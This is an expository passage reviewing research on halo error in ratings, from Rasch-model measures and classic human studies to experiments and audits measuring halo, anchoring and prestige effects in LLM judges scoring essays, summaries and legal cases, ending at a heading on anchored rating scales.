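Pₖ and Pₖ₋₁ are the probabilities of score k and of the score just below it. On the right, θₙ is the quality of the text, αⱼ is the severity of the rater, δᵢ is the difficulty of the trait, and τₖ is the difficulty of the step up to score k. For example, if an essay's quality is 1.0, the rater's severity 0.4, the trait's difficulty 0.5 and the step's difficulty 0.1, the right side is 0 and the two scores are equally likely. If the rater were one unit less severe, the higher score would be about 2.7 times as likely as the lower one.

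This model has no term for halo. Jin and Chiu added one in 2022 by dividing the raters into two classes, normal raters and halo raters:

log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = θₙ − αⱼ − (1 − xⱼ)(δᵢ + τᵢₖ) − xⱼ(δ* + τ*ₖ)

For a normal rater, xⱼ is 0 and each trait has its own difficulty and steps. For a halo rater, xⱼ is 1 and all traits share a single difficulty, δ*, and a single set of steps, as if the rater were scoring one general trait repeatedly. The estimate of xⱼ falls between 0 and 1 and can be read as the probability that the rater belongs to the halo class. In Jin and Chiu's simulations, the model classified over 99% of raters correctly.

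Eckes and Jin applied this model to essays from TestDaF, a German exam for international students who want to study in Germany. In the first of two datasets, 18 trained raters scored 307 examinees on three criteria. Only one rater had an estimate well above .5, and it was very uncertain (.74, standard error .44). In the second dataset, 12 trained raters scored 206 examinees on nine criteria, and three raters had estimates between .95 and 1.0 with fairly small errors. Even there, the model with a halo class fitted the data no better than the ordinary one, and the two models' rankings of examinees differed by about one place on average.

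These findings suggest little halo among TestDaF raters, but the method could easily have missed some. Each rater had scored only 19 to 68 essays in the first dataset and about 30 in the second. The criteria were also mostly similar in difficulty. A rater who gives the same scores for argument and structure stands out if argument is much harder, but if the two are equally hard, a careful rater would give them similar scores too. Eckes and Jin acknowledge both problems.

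The model also defines halo more narrowly than the formula does. A rater might always score argument half a point below structure, as the difficulties require, but raise both scores when the essay makes a good impression. This rater has a halo, with a positive h, but would probably end up in the normal class because the scores still reflect the differences in difficulty. A rater who judges each trait independently but sees no difference in difficulty between them could end up in the halo class.

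It is also unclear whether raters divide into two stable classes. Murphy and Anhalt (1992), in *Is Halo Error a Property of the Rater*, measured the same raters' halo more than once. It was moderately stable when the raters saw the same people and the same performances again. The average stability coefficient was only .20 when the behaviour changed, and .18 when the people changed as well. A rater who shows strong halo on one batch of essays may therefore show much less on the next.

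### Residual halo

The other approach keeps the ordinary Rasch model and examines its residuals. The model gives an expected score for every rating, and the residual is the actual score minus the expected one. If a rater gives an essay 4 for both grammar and argument, and the expected scores are 3.2 and 2.9, the residuals are 0.8 and 1.1. When a rater's residuals for two traits tend to be positive together on some essays and negative together on others, they correlate. The rater's residual halo is the average of these correlations over all pairs of traits.

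A rater's severity cannot produce these correlated residuals, because the model has already subtracted it from every essay. Differences in overall quality between essays cannot produce them either, as long as the model has estimated that quality correctly. However, the ordinary model gives each essay only one overall quality. Among essays of the same overall quality, those with a rich vocabulary may also tend to have varied sentences, and accurate scores would then leave correlated residuals for those two traits. A rater may also have good reasons to think an essay is better than the other raters do. All of that rater's residuals for the essay then rise together, and the measure cannot distinguish this opinion from halo.

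Some researchers instead use fit statistics, which measure how large the residuals are. These are harder to interpret because, as Eckes and Jin explain, halo makes residuals smaller than expected when traits are similar in difficulty and larger when the traits' difficulties differ a lot.

### Twelve LLM judges compared with trained raters

Sunkavalli's audit from August 2026 is the most detailed attempt to measure halo in LLM judges this way. It used twelve judges: six Claude models from Anthropic, three Nova models from Amazon, two Llama models from Meta, and Qwen3-32B. They scored the 977 Portuguese essays and 1,400 English essays from ASAP, a public collection in which two trained raters had independently scored every essay.

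Sunkavalli preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for testing them in advance, and amended the plan once, before the main analysis and before the judges had scored the English essays. The original date is recorded only in Sunkavalli's own files, so no outside party can confirm it. The audit does report results that went against its hypotheses, and it lists the later changes that affected its analyses.

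On the Portuguese essays, the average raw correlation among each judge's five trait scores ranged from .48 to .79. Residual halo ranged from .15 to .49, with a mean of .264.

| Judge | Average difference from human scores (scale 0–1000) | Correlation with human scores | Residual halo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −56 | .51 | .15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −101 | .51 | .15 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −40 | .53 | .16 |
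| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −137 | .52 | .19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −189 | .53 | .20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −127 | .55 | .22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −147 | .56 | .22 |
| Nova Lite | −148 | .47 | .25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +30 | .50 | .38 |
| Nova Pro | −63 | .51 | .38 |
| Qwen3-32B | −55 | .49 | .38 |
| Nova 2 Lite | −23 | .50 | .49 |

Residual halo is clearly distinct from severity here. Nova 2 Lite had the average score closest to the human average but the most residual halo, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most severe judge, had less than half as much. Correlation with human scores would not have revealed the difference in residual halo either, since Nova 2 Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had almost equal correlations. Newer models did not always have less residual halo. Llama 4 Maverick had much less than Llama 3.3, but Nova 2 Lite had about twice as much as Nova Lite.

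All these figures come from joint scoring. In a small follow-up trial, separate scoring roughly halved residual halo, so at least some of it seems to depend on whether the judge scores the traits together.

#### The preregistered comparison

To judge whether .264 is large, Sunkavalli needed human raters for comparison. The Portuguese collection has only one set of human scores for each essay and doesn't identify the raters, so Sunkavalli used two sets of ASAP essays, numbers 7 and 8, for which both trained raters had given trait scores.

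Those raters' residual halo was between .00 and .07 on set 7 and about .26 on set 8, with an average of .148. The twelve judges averaged .264, which exceeds the human average by .116 and meets the preregistered criterion of a difference greater than .10. Five of the judges met the criterion individually.

This was a very narrow pass, and it depended on averaging two quite different groups of human scores. The judges had far more halo than the set 7 raters but about the same amount as the set 8 raters. The preregistration also hadn't fully specified the rule for passing. The judges' figure came from Portuguese essays scored with one rubric, while the human figure came from English essays scored with other rubrics, so the Rasch model may have removed more of the true correlation in one case than in the other.

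#### The same-instrument check

Sunkavalli then had the judges score the set 7 and set 8 essays on the same traits as the human raters, which took 7,700 more calls. This time a single Rasch model for each set included both the judges and the human raters, and the result was the opposite of the earlier one.

| | LLM judges, range | LLM judges, median | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | .07–.36 | .19 | .36 and .47 |
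| Set 8 | .27–.58 | .37 | .53 and .59 |

On set 7, no judge had more residual halo than either human rater. On set 8, Nova Pro and Qwen3-32B fell between the two human raters, and the other judges were below both.

Sunkavalli treats this check as the better estimate but still calls the question unresolved. The check was not preregistered. Sunkavalli ran it when the first result was already known, after an independent review pointed out the problem of comparing different rubrics. Sunkavalli admits that a clear failure of the original hypothesis might not have prompted a second look. If researchers recheck only the results that come out one way, the surviving results will be biased even when each recheck is sound.

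The other reason is that the same human raters had very different residual halo in the two analyses. It ranged from .00 to .26 when Sunkavalli fitted the model to the human scores alone, and from .36 to .59 when the model also included the LLM judges' scores. The human scores were identical in both analyses. Sunkavalli concludes that researchers cannot meaningfully compare residual halo across studies that use different rubrics or fit the model to different groups of raters, and calls for a preregistered study in which LLM judges and humans use the same instrument from the start.

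The likely cause is how the model estimates an essay's quality. With only two raters, each rater's own scores provide about half of the information for that estimate. If one rater overrates an essay on every trait, the model attributes part of the excess to the essay, and the residuals shrink. The human-only analysis therefore probably understated the raters' halo, which would have made the LLM judges look worse in the first comparison.

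The joint analysis may have the opposite problem. The 7,700 calls work out to eleven LLM judges for each of the 700 essays, compared with two human raters, so the quality estimates mostly reflected the LLMs' ratings. A human rater who scored an essay higher or lower overall than the LLMs did would have residuals in the same direction on every trait, and the measure would count this as halo.

Such disagreements were probably common. In the audit's main analysis of four ASAP sets, the best judge's scores correlated with one human rater's at .51 to .69, depending on the set, while the two human raters' scores correlated with each other at .62 to .77. The pooled human scores for the Portuguese essays also fit this explanation. Their residual halo was .48 in a model that also included twelve LLM judges, almost as high as the worst judge's.

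So the check removes the evidence that LLM judges have more halo than trained raters, but it isn't strong evidence that they have less. A more balanced study would use similar numbers of humans and LLMs, or estimate each essay's quality from raters outside both groups. It might also let the judges reason before scoring, which the 100-token limit prevented here.

### Traits in other Rasch studies of LLM raters

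Two other studies from 2026 fitted many-facet Rasch models to LLM ratings of several traits. Neither used residual halo as its main measure, but both provide evidence about whether LLMs distinguish between the traits.

*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) compared eight human raters with 17 open-weight models of at most 14 billion parameters. Both groups had rated 1,600 summaries of news articles on coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. For each trait of each summary, the study averaged the absolute values of each group's residuals. It labelled a rating task "hard" for humans or for LLMs if this average was above the group's median.

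Consistency was hard for the LLMs in 74.7% of cases and for the humans in 50.8%, while coherence was hard for the LLMs in 34.8% and for the humans in 57.3%. The LLMs' high figure for consistency means that their consistency scores departed from the model's predictions more than their scores for other traits did. It doesn't mean that they were worse at consistency than the humans, because each group had its own median.

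If every judge had based all four scores on the same shared impression, consistency would probably not stand out so much. The judges therefore probably did not treat it as just another measure of general quality, though they may have disagreed about it or scored it erratically. To estimate how much halo there was, one would need to know whether a judge's residuals on different traits went in the same direction, which the size of the residuals does not show.

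*Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) studied nine LLMs, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, as raters of hateful social media comments. The LLMs answered ten questions about each comment, including whether it was insulting, whether it dehumanised a group, and whether it called for violence or genocide. One question asked directly whether the comment was hate speech. An earlier project had put the same questions to more than 11,000 human raters, so Sachdeva and Boudol could compare the LLMs against a human scale.

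The LLMs' strictness varied by question. In 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question, it differed significantly from what the model's general severity and the human scale predicted. All nine LLMs were more likely than expected to call a comment hate speech, but they were generally less likely than expected to say that it dehumanised people or called for violence or genocide. After examining the largest disagreements with humans, Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the LLMs read the most serious questions more literally and apply the hate speech label more broadly.

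When the researchers built a scale from the LLM ratings alone, dehumanisation, violence and genocide were much further apart in difficulty than on the human scale. Jin and Chiu's model predicts the opposite for halo raters, who treat all traits as equally difficult. But difficulty is an average over all comments, so an LLM could keep genocide and insult far apart in difficulty and still let a comment's hostile tone raise its ratings on both.

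## Experiments that change one trait and test the ratings of others

Experiments can measure halo without an estimate of the true correlation between traits, which statistical methods need. A researcher changes something that should affect the rater's general impression, keeps a particular trait the same, and checks whether the rating of that trait changes.

In the formula Rⱼ = Tⱼ + hG + eⱼ, lowering the impression G by one standard deviation without changing the trait Tⱼ lowers the average rating of that trait by h. The true correlation between traits doesn't affect this difference, because Tⱼ is the same with and without the change. The random noise eⱼ averages out over enough ratings.

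Changing one trait and testing the ratings of others can reveal a halo effect only if the other traits stay the same. Deleting a paragraph makes an essay less complete, but it may also weaken the argument, and then a lower argument score would be right. We also can't use these experiments to determine how much of the correlation in everyday ratings comes from halo, because researchers often make a large change so that they can detect its effect, and raters may seldom see differences that big.

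### The warm and the cold instructor

Nisbett and Wilson filmed two interviews, each about seven minutes long, with a Belgian instructor who spoke English with a fairly strong French accent. He answered the same questions about teaching in both. In the warm version he welcomed and enjoyed class discussion. In the cold version he allowed little discussion and set weekly quizzes because he didn't trust students to do the reading.

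The raters were 118 psychology students at the University of Michigan, and each saw only one version. They rated on an eight-point scale how much they would like the teacher. Then they rated his appearance, mannerisms and accent from "extremely appealing" to "extremely irritating".

Liking averaged 5.48 for the warm version and 3.18 for the cold one. Most students who saw the warm version found his appearance and mannerisms appealing, and most who saw the cold version found them irritating. The warm group split about equally on his accent, but the overwhelming majority of the cold group found it irritating.

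The instructor might have smiled more when he was acting warm, which would have made him look better. To check this, Nisbett and Wilson showed both interviews without sound to 34 other students, whose ratings of his appearance and mannerisms hardly differed between the versions. This result is informative even though the group was small. In the main experiment, appearance ratings differed by 4.71 times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). If his visible behaviour alone had caused this, the expected difference with 34 students would be about 2.5 standard errors, but the actual difference was less than one.

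The silent videos could not test the accent. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the instructor might have sounded less harsh in the warm role, so the accent result is weaker than the other two.

Students rated how they would feel about each characteristic if they took a course from this teacher. An accent may really be more irritating in a teacher one dislikes, and if so, the cold group predicted its feelings correctly. Liking still influenced the ratings, but they are less clearly mistaken than the marks for citations given to an essay that had none.

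Nisbett and Wilson also asked 34 of the 118 students whether liking the teacher had affected their other ratings. Most said it had not, and those who thought it had were evenly split on whether it had raised or lowered them. Another 56 students answered the reverse question, whether his appearance, mannerisms and accent had affected how much they liked him. Those who saw the cold version believed all three had made them like him less.

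The cold group had the direction of influence backwards, although Nisbett and Wilson concede that these students may have been partly right if, for example, the accent was unattractive to begin with. In interviews afterwards, most students still denied any influence, some heatedly. Asking raters is therefore a poor way to find out whether the halo effect influences their ratings.

Nisbett and Wilson also describe an experiment by Landy and Sigall (1974) in which male students rated an essay. The students rated it higher when they believed that an attractive woman had written it than when they believed that an unattractive woman had, especially if the essay was poor. Texts suit this kind of experiment well because a researcher can keep every word the same, or change a few words and know exactly which ones.

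### Damaging one aspect of a text

LLM judges are also convenient subjects because they can score both versions of a text in separate calls, without the other version in the prompt. A student who saw both interviews would have guessed the purpose of the study.

*Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) applied this approach to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Prometheus, a smaller model trained specifically for judging. (NLG is natural language generation, the production of text by computers.) All three models are now old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but the design is still one of the most thorough.

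The researchers started with 1,000 texts, including summaries of news articles and conversations. They had GPT-4 damage each text in 18 ways, each aimed at one aspect of quality. One summary was about Josh, who wants to buy a tablet but doesn't know which brand to choose. To damage its grammar, GPT-4 misspelled words or used the wrong verb forms. To make it contradict the original conversation, GPT-4 wrote that Apple was the best brand, although Josh's friend had recommended others. The judges then scored the original and damaged versions on eleven aspects, with a separate prompt for each.

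To check whether changing one trait left the others alone, Hu and colleagues also had 40 people decide which aspects each change should affect in a sample of the texts. When people had detailed definitions of the aspects, their decisions matched the researchers' expectations in 94.4% of cases.

The table gives the average drop in GPT-3.5's scores after four of the changes.

| Change to the text | Grammar | Coherence | Simplicity | Non-contradiction | Overall |
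|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.30 | 1.22 | 1.70 |
| Conflicting fact | 2.78 | 2.91 | 2.54 | 3.68 | 3.09 |
| Invented details | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.10 | 1.18 | 0.39 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.12 |

The clearest evidence of halo is the drop in the grammar score after a conflicting fact was introduced. The new sentence about Apple is as grammatical as the old one, yet the grammar score fell by 2.78 points, three quarters as much as the non-contradiction score. Even more strangely, a conflicting fact lowered the coherence score by 2.91 points, while putting the sentences in the wrong order, which does make a text less coherent, lowered it by only 0.15.

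Some of the other drops may be justified. Invented details make sentences longer and more complicated, so the text is less simple. Misspellings can make a word hard to recognise, which might affect more than grammar, though the human checkers did not think they should affect coherence or simplicity.

Each aspect had its own prompt, so earlier scores for other aspects cannot have caused these drops. In a preliminary test, however, Hu and colleagues noticed that when GPT-3.5 wrote an analysis before scoring one aspect, it sometimes commented on others. The analysis could therefore have introduced a halo effect into the score.

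GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should fall, but worse at keeping the others unchanged. It reacted especially strongly to bad grammar and contradictions. Prometheus was worst at both and barely distinguished the aspects.

Both counts matter because a judge that gave every text the same score would never show halo in such a test. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the same point about seven newer judges in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, arguing that a valid judge must keep its verdict when an edit preserves the quality being judged and change it when a minimal edit alters that quality.

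#### Spelling and fluency in newer tests

*Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) reports a much more encouraging result from a test of a GPT-5-based system for scoring students' personal and professional skills, such as teamwork. Students read about a situation, for example two friends clashing over a group project, and wrote how they would handle it. The students' test was not meant to measure writing quality.

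Walsh and Ivan changed characters at random in 545 responses. The original responses scored an average of 3.11 on a scale from 1 to 5. When each character had a 30% chance of being changed, which left the text barely legible, the average was 2.98. It fell to 2.24 at 40% and 1.70 at 50%, but much of the content could no longer be recovered at those rates, so a lower score was reasonable.

Spelling affected the marks that trainee teachers gave in Trüb and colleagues' study, so this system was probably less prone to that kind of halo than they were. Its design may have helped, because the LLM looked for specific features, such as suggesting ways to resolve a conflict, and a separate statistical model, fitted to ratings by trained people, combined them into a score. The evidence on halo is limited, though. The researchers who tested the system work for the company that developed it, and they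 report one score per response, so the effect on different traits is unknown.

*How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports that fluency affected LLM judges' assessments of accuracy. In one test, the judges assessed a model's answers to factual questions, 44.8% of which were correct. Qwen3-8B accepted 63.0% of the answers when it saw them alone and 91.0% when it also saw the reasoning that led to them. DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted fewer answers when it saw the reasoning, dropping from 45.2% to 24.4%. When the researchers inserted factual statements that broke up the flow of the reasoning, nearly all the judges accepted fewer answers.

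The insertions did not change whether an answer was correct. But reasoning is evidence about an answer, so a judge that can't otherwise tell whether the answer is correct may reasonably treat a disjointed argument as a sign that it is wrong. This is closer to the weak form of the halo effect, in which a rater uses an impression to fill in missing information, than to lowering a grammar score because of a wrong fact.

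### Earlier scores in the context

In joint scoring, halo may also arise because a judge's earlier scores can affect later ones. Psychologists call the effect of an earlier number on a later estimate "anchoring".

In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score news summaries for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance, in that order and in one response. Its scores for coherence and consistency correlated at .979, compared with .315 for human experts. They interpret this as anchoring, and think it is strong enough to make the scores worse.

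The correlation alone doesn't show that one score affected the other, because the same impression could have shaped both. The human correlation is also a slightly misleading comparison, because the experts gave most summaries a 4 or 5 for consistency, and scores that vary so little tend to correlate weakly with anything.

Stureborg and colleagues then ran an experiment in which they changed the order of the traits. The summaries stayed the same, so their true coherence did too. When GPT-3.5-Turbo scored coherence first, its scores had a rank correlation of .400 with the experts' scores. The correlation fell to .391 when coherence came second and .359 when it came third, then rose slightly to .368 when it came fourth. Scoring other traits first seems to have made the coherence scores less accurate, but the effect was small, and the experiment did not measure whether coherence scores moved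 towards the earlier ones.

A better test would change the earlier score itself. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) did this in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, with eight models and 20 texts of moderate to good quality. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a random "prior score" between 0 and 3.99 on a five-point scale. Nothing in the prompt indicated that the score was random.

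Seven of the eight models gave lower scores in this condition than with no information about earlier attempts. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell most, by 0.71 points on average, and GPT-4.1's fell by 0.41. Llama 3.1 8B's scores hardly changed. With a pass mark of 4.0, Claude 4.5 Sonnet's pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

The texts were equally good in all conditions, so the judges were wrong to lower their scores. But lowering them was not necessarily unreasonable, since a real earlier evaluation would have been useful evidence.

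The number itself is also unlikely to have pulled the scores down. In a closer analysis of selected models, Kapetanovic and colleagues found that telling the judges about earlier attempts had a marked effect, while the size of the prior score made comparatively little difference. If the judges had moved towards the number, a prior score of 1 should have lowered their scores much more than a prior score of 3.9. Any score below the pass mark may instead have worked like a bad reputation, by identifying the text as one that had failed.

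The prior score was for the same text as a whole, not for another trait. The experiment makes it plausible that a low grammar score would lower the argument score that follows it, but does not test this. Researchers could do so by fixing the grammar score at a low or high value in an otherwise identical response and letting the judge continue to the argument score.

### Prestige in court cases

*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested for halo effects from prestige. Liu had five LLMs (ChatGPT 5 Instant, ChatGPT 5 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1) decide invented legal cases. The two versions of each case differed in only one detail, and Liu aimed for ten usable answers from each model on each version.

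In the first case, employees sued a company for discrimination. All five models awarded them more if the company was prestigious. Awards against the prestigious company ranged from about 1.6 times those against an ordinary one for ChatGPT 5 Thinking ($21.8 million versus $13.9 million) to about 3.1 times for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Liu's benchmark for human decisions is 3 times.

In another case, an embezzler was either a doctor or a receptionist. DeepSeek V3.1 gave the doctor about a year more in prison. The differences for the other models that answered were small and went in both directions. In human studies, the doctor's sentence would be about eight months longer.

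These results are hard to interpret as a halo effect, because the changed detail could have affected which decision was right. A prestigious company probably pays higher salaries, so its employees may have lost more money, and a doctor who steals from patients arguably betrays more trust than a receptionist does. An ordinary halo effect should also have made the models more lenient towards prestigious defendants, but the models were harsher or about the same.

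Liu's third case varied whether an expert witness came from Yale or Ohio State, and asked how likely a death sentence was on a scale from 1 to 10. Ratings were 0.1 to 0.6 points lower with the Yale expert, compared with 1.5 points lower in human studies. An expert's affiliation doesn't change the facts about the defendant, though it may be a reasonable clue to competence. However, as Liu describes the case, the expert testified that the defendant was mentally fit to stand trial, so a more persuasive expert should, if anything, have made a death sentence more likely.

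Another part of the study is closer to Nisbett and Wilson's design, although Liu treats it as a separate bias. The models rated the moral character of Lucia, a student who lends a classmate an iPad. In one version of the story, the classmate breaks it. Lucia acts the same in both versions, but all five models rated her character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when the iPad was broken. People raise such ratings by about 0.5 points. The damage could not have changed Lucia's character, and sympathy for her seems to have raised the scores, although the evidence comes from only a few runs of one short story.

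### Three causal models

Psychologists have three models of halo, which attribute it to a general impression, to one salient trait or to raters not distinguishing well enough between traits. The general impression model had fitted human ratings best, but perhaps only because of the situations in which people gave the ratings. Lance and colleagues therefore designed experimental conditions to produce each kind of halo. Halo from a general impression appeared even in the conditions meant to produce the other two kinds. The researchers concluded that halo is a single phenomenon and proposed defining it as the influence of a general impression on ratings of specific qualities. Solomonson and Lance later found no relationship between halo and the true correlation between traits, and interpreted this as further support for the general impression model.

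The finding that spelling and vocabulary sway an essay's marks for other qualities is compatible with this if bad spelling lowers the teacher's general impression, which then lowers the other marks. To tell the models apart, researchers need to change several traits in turn, as Hu and colleagues did.

If a single salient trait caused all the halo, damaging that trait would lower the scores for other traits, but damaging other traits would not change the score for the salient one. GPT-3.5's ratings don't fit this pattern, because a conflicting fact lowered the score it gave for grammar, and misspellings lowered the score it gave for non-contradiction.

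The general impression model in its simplest form predicts that all the undamaged traits lose the same amount. A conflicting fact lowered the ratings for grammar, coherence and simplicity by nearly equal amounts, between 2.54 and 2.91. Misspellings had a less even effect, lowering simplicity by 1.30 but informativeness by only 0.61. Hu and colleagues observe that grammatical errors generally affected aspects related to readability more than less related ones, as one would expect if GPT-3.5 partly confused traits with similar meanings. The old judges therefore seem to have combined a general impression with poor discrimination between traits, although Hu and colleagues did not set out to test these models of the halo effect.

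#### Directions inside small language models

Researchers can also examine the calculations behind a language model's score. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026) did this in *Inside the Scorer* with 25 small base models, which are trained to predict text but not to follow instructions. The models scored answers from a Taiwanese test of English writing.

Huang and colleagues took 26 good answers and had another LLM damage one trait at a time, such as grammar, vocabulary or the relevance of the argument. Two trained raters checked every damaged answer. For each trait, the researchers subtracted the model's average internal activity on the damaged answers from its average activity on the originals. For grammar, for example, the result is a direction in the model's internal space that represents the difference between good and bad grammar.

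If the models could not distinguish the traits, these directions would all be the same. They were nearly the same for short answers but partly separate for the longer tasks. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, grammar and vocabulary scored .49 in the longer tasks, and grammar and relevance of the argument scored −.10.

Next, the researchers added a direction to the model's activity while it was scoring, a technique called steering. If the grammar direction controlled a separate judgment of grammar, adding it should have changed the score of an answer with damaged grammar much more than adding the vocabulary direction did. The difference was only about 2% of the effect, and the researchers could not detect it in any of the ten comparisons with reliable measurements. This was true even of the seven models that agreed best with human raters.

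So in the longer tasks, the models' internal activity distinguished bad grammar from a bad argument, but the score depended mostly on something the directions had in common. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may mirror halo in human ratings. The result fits the general-impression explanation of halo better than the inadequate-discrimination one. However, the largest model had only about 10 billion parameters, and each direction came from between 5 and 12 pairs of answers. Much larger models trained to follow instructions may not work the same way.

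Huang and colleagues point out that an LLM judge's plausible explanation of a score does not guarantee that the model applied the separate criteria. The students in the experiment who denied that liking had influenced them also gave plausible explanations.

### Halo changes with the situation

A judge's halo on one set of texts may be a poor guide to its halo on another. In Murphy and Anhalt's laboratory study, a rater's halo was moderately stable only if the people and their behaviour stayed the same. They again found very little stability in real teacher ratings when the teacher, the teacher's role or the semester changed. They concluded that halo depends partly on the rating situation and is not a fixed characteristic of the rater or the people rated.

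Halo in LLM judges' ratings may also depend partly on what they are rating. In Sunkavalli's audit, the judges' median residual halo was about twice as high on one set of English essays as on the other, though the sets had different rubrics, which could explain some of the gap. Differences between the judges were more consistent than Murphy and Anhalt's results might suggest, since Nova Pro and Qwen3-32B had high residual halo in both Portuguese and English. But Nova 2 Lite, the worst judge on the Portuguese essays, did not stand out in the same way on the English ones.

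If halo depends on the situation, developers cannot test an LLM judge once and assume the result applies to every rubric. Unlike employers, though, they can repeat the test on any new rubric by damaging one trait at a time.

### Which causes could a language model share?

In *Ubiquitous Halo* (1981), the psychologist William Cooper listed six sources of correlated ratings. One is the true correlation between traits, which isn't an error and affects both human and LLM ratings. The other five are too little evidence about the person, an overall impression that overwhelms the separate traits, vague definitions of the traits, a rater who lacks motivation or knowledge, and distorted memories.

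One possible explanation for the halo effect is that the rater has too little evidence about a trait. A manager who has seen an employee only in meetings must guess how they treat customers, and bases the guess on a general impression of the employee. An LLM judge usually has the whole text, but may still lack the evidence to rate a particular trait. It can assess whether an essay is fluent, but may be unable to tell whether an obscure date is right. The effect of fluent reasoning on judgments of correctness fits this explanation. One could test it by giving the judge the correct answers and checking whether the effect disappears.

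The explanation that an overall impression overwhelms judgments of separate traits has the most direct experimental support in LLMs. Hu and colleagues found this effect in the scores of old models, and Huang and colleagues found something similar inside small ones. Misspellings barely affected Walsh and Ivan's system, which suggests that the effect is not inevitable.

Vague definitions probably add to the halo effect in LLMs but are probably not its main cause. If a rubric doesn't explain how coherence differs from fluency, a human rater may score both as general quality, and an LLM might do the same. Hu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 with five versions of each definition, from a bare term to a detailed description. With less detail, its scores for different aspects became more alike. But detailed definitions did not reliably stop scores from falling when they should have stayed the same,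 and much of the confusion persisted even when the prompt contained no definition. The researchers suspect that GPT-3.5 relied mainly on the name of each aspect, whose meaning it had learned in training.

**Motivation and knowledge.** A tired or uninterested manager may give the same rating for everything to finish sooner. This explanation fits LLM judges badly, since a judge that scores each essay in a new call does not get tired. If low motivation is comparable to a short response with no room for reasoning, more reasoning should reduce halo, but so far the results are disappointing. Hu and colleagues had the judges list specific problems before scoring, or check afterwards that they had applied only the right criterion, and neither method had a generally significant effect. In a test on one model and task, Kapetanovic and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning did not reduce the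 effect of a prior score. Lack of knowledge is a more plausible cause, since Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter model, confused the aspects most. But its training could also explain this, because GPT-4 produced the training data.

Managers often rate a year's work from memory. As they forget the details, their ratings drift towards their beliefs about which traits go together, so someone who remembers an employee as punctual may also "remember" them as careful. An LLM judge doesn't have to recall the essay it is scoring, because the text is in its prompt. But it could have learned similar associations between traits. Good spelling and accurate facts probably go together in most of the text that LLMs learn from, and a model that predicts text well would learn this. None of these experiments tests that inference.

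LLM judges also have possible causes of halo that Cooper could not have considered. One is earlier scores in the context, although people who fill in a rating form can also look back at what they wrote. Another is familiarity. Stureborg and colleagues measured the perplexity of each summary, which is lower when the text is more predictable to a language model. For all four traits, the summaries that GPT-4 gave the top score had lower average perplexity than those that human experts gave the top score. For coherence, the averages were 5.34 and 6.36.

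If predictable wording raises every trait score, it would act much like a general impression. This evidence is only correlational, and good summaries may be easier to predict. But GPT-4 also gave higher scores when the original news article was more predictable, and the experts did not. If predictable articles were just easier to summarise well, the experts would presumably have given higher scores too. Researchers could test whether predictable wording causes halo by rewriting summaries in less predictable words, having people confirm that the coherence and the facts are unchanged, and comparing the scores.

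## Trials of anchored scales, rating order and separate scoring

Vague trait definitions look like the easiest to fix of the causes of halo on Cooper's list. An employer can rewrite a rating form more easily than it can let a supervisor see more of an employee's work. Psychologists put a lot of work into better forms in the 1960s and 1970s, and developers of LLM judges now do the same with rubrics.

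### How to build a behaviorally anchored scale

A plain rating scale gives the name of a trait and a row of numbers, perhaps with "poor" and "excellent" at the ends. Two supervisors may mean different things by a 5, and they may count the same behavior toward different traits, such as initiative and cooperation. A behaviorally anchored rating scale has concrete examples of behavior next to its points.

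Smith and Kendall (1963) introduced the method in *Retranslation of Expectations*, which describes scales for rating nurses. People who know the job well, in this case head nurses, agree on the traits that matter and write down incidents of good, average and poor performance on each. A second group then sorts the unlabelled incidents by the trait each seems to illustrate. Smith and Kendall called this step retranslation, because translators similarly check their work by having someone else translate it back. The researchers drop incidents that the second group sorts inconsistently. Judges then rate how good or bad the behaviour in each remaining incident is. The researchers also drop incidents on which the judges disagree widely, and place each of the others on the scale at its average rating.

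Suppose a hospital builds a scale for record-keeping and asks twenty nurses to sort the incidents. Eighteen of them assign "filled in the dose but not the time" to record-keeping, so it stays. "Stayed late to explain the chart to a worried family" gets eleven votes for communication and nine for record-keeping, so the hospital drops it. The finished scale might look like this:

| Position (1–7) | This nurse could be expected to... |
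|---|---|
| 6.6 | notice that a dose in the chart doesn't match the prescription, and sort it out before the next shift |
| 5.3 | enter every medication within a few minutes of giving it |
| 3.9 | complete all entries by the end of the shift, some of them from memory |
| 2.4 | fill in the dose but not the time |
| 1.2 | record a check that they didn't make |

The supervisor doesn't need to have seen any of the events described in the anchors. They pick the point on the scale that best fits what they would expect of the nurse.

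While developing scales like Smith and Kendall's, Sprecher (1965), in *Clarifying Anchored Rating Scales Based on Performance Incidents*, used factor analysis to split a rating of engineers into distinct components.

Retranslation should help if raters confuse the traits with one another, but it is less clear why it would help if a general impression influences their ratings. A supervisor who admires a nurse may expect the best behaviour on every scale, however distinct the examples are. Asking supervisors what they expect might even encourage this, because they have to guess about behaviour they haven't seen.

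### Anchored scales compared with plain ones

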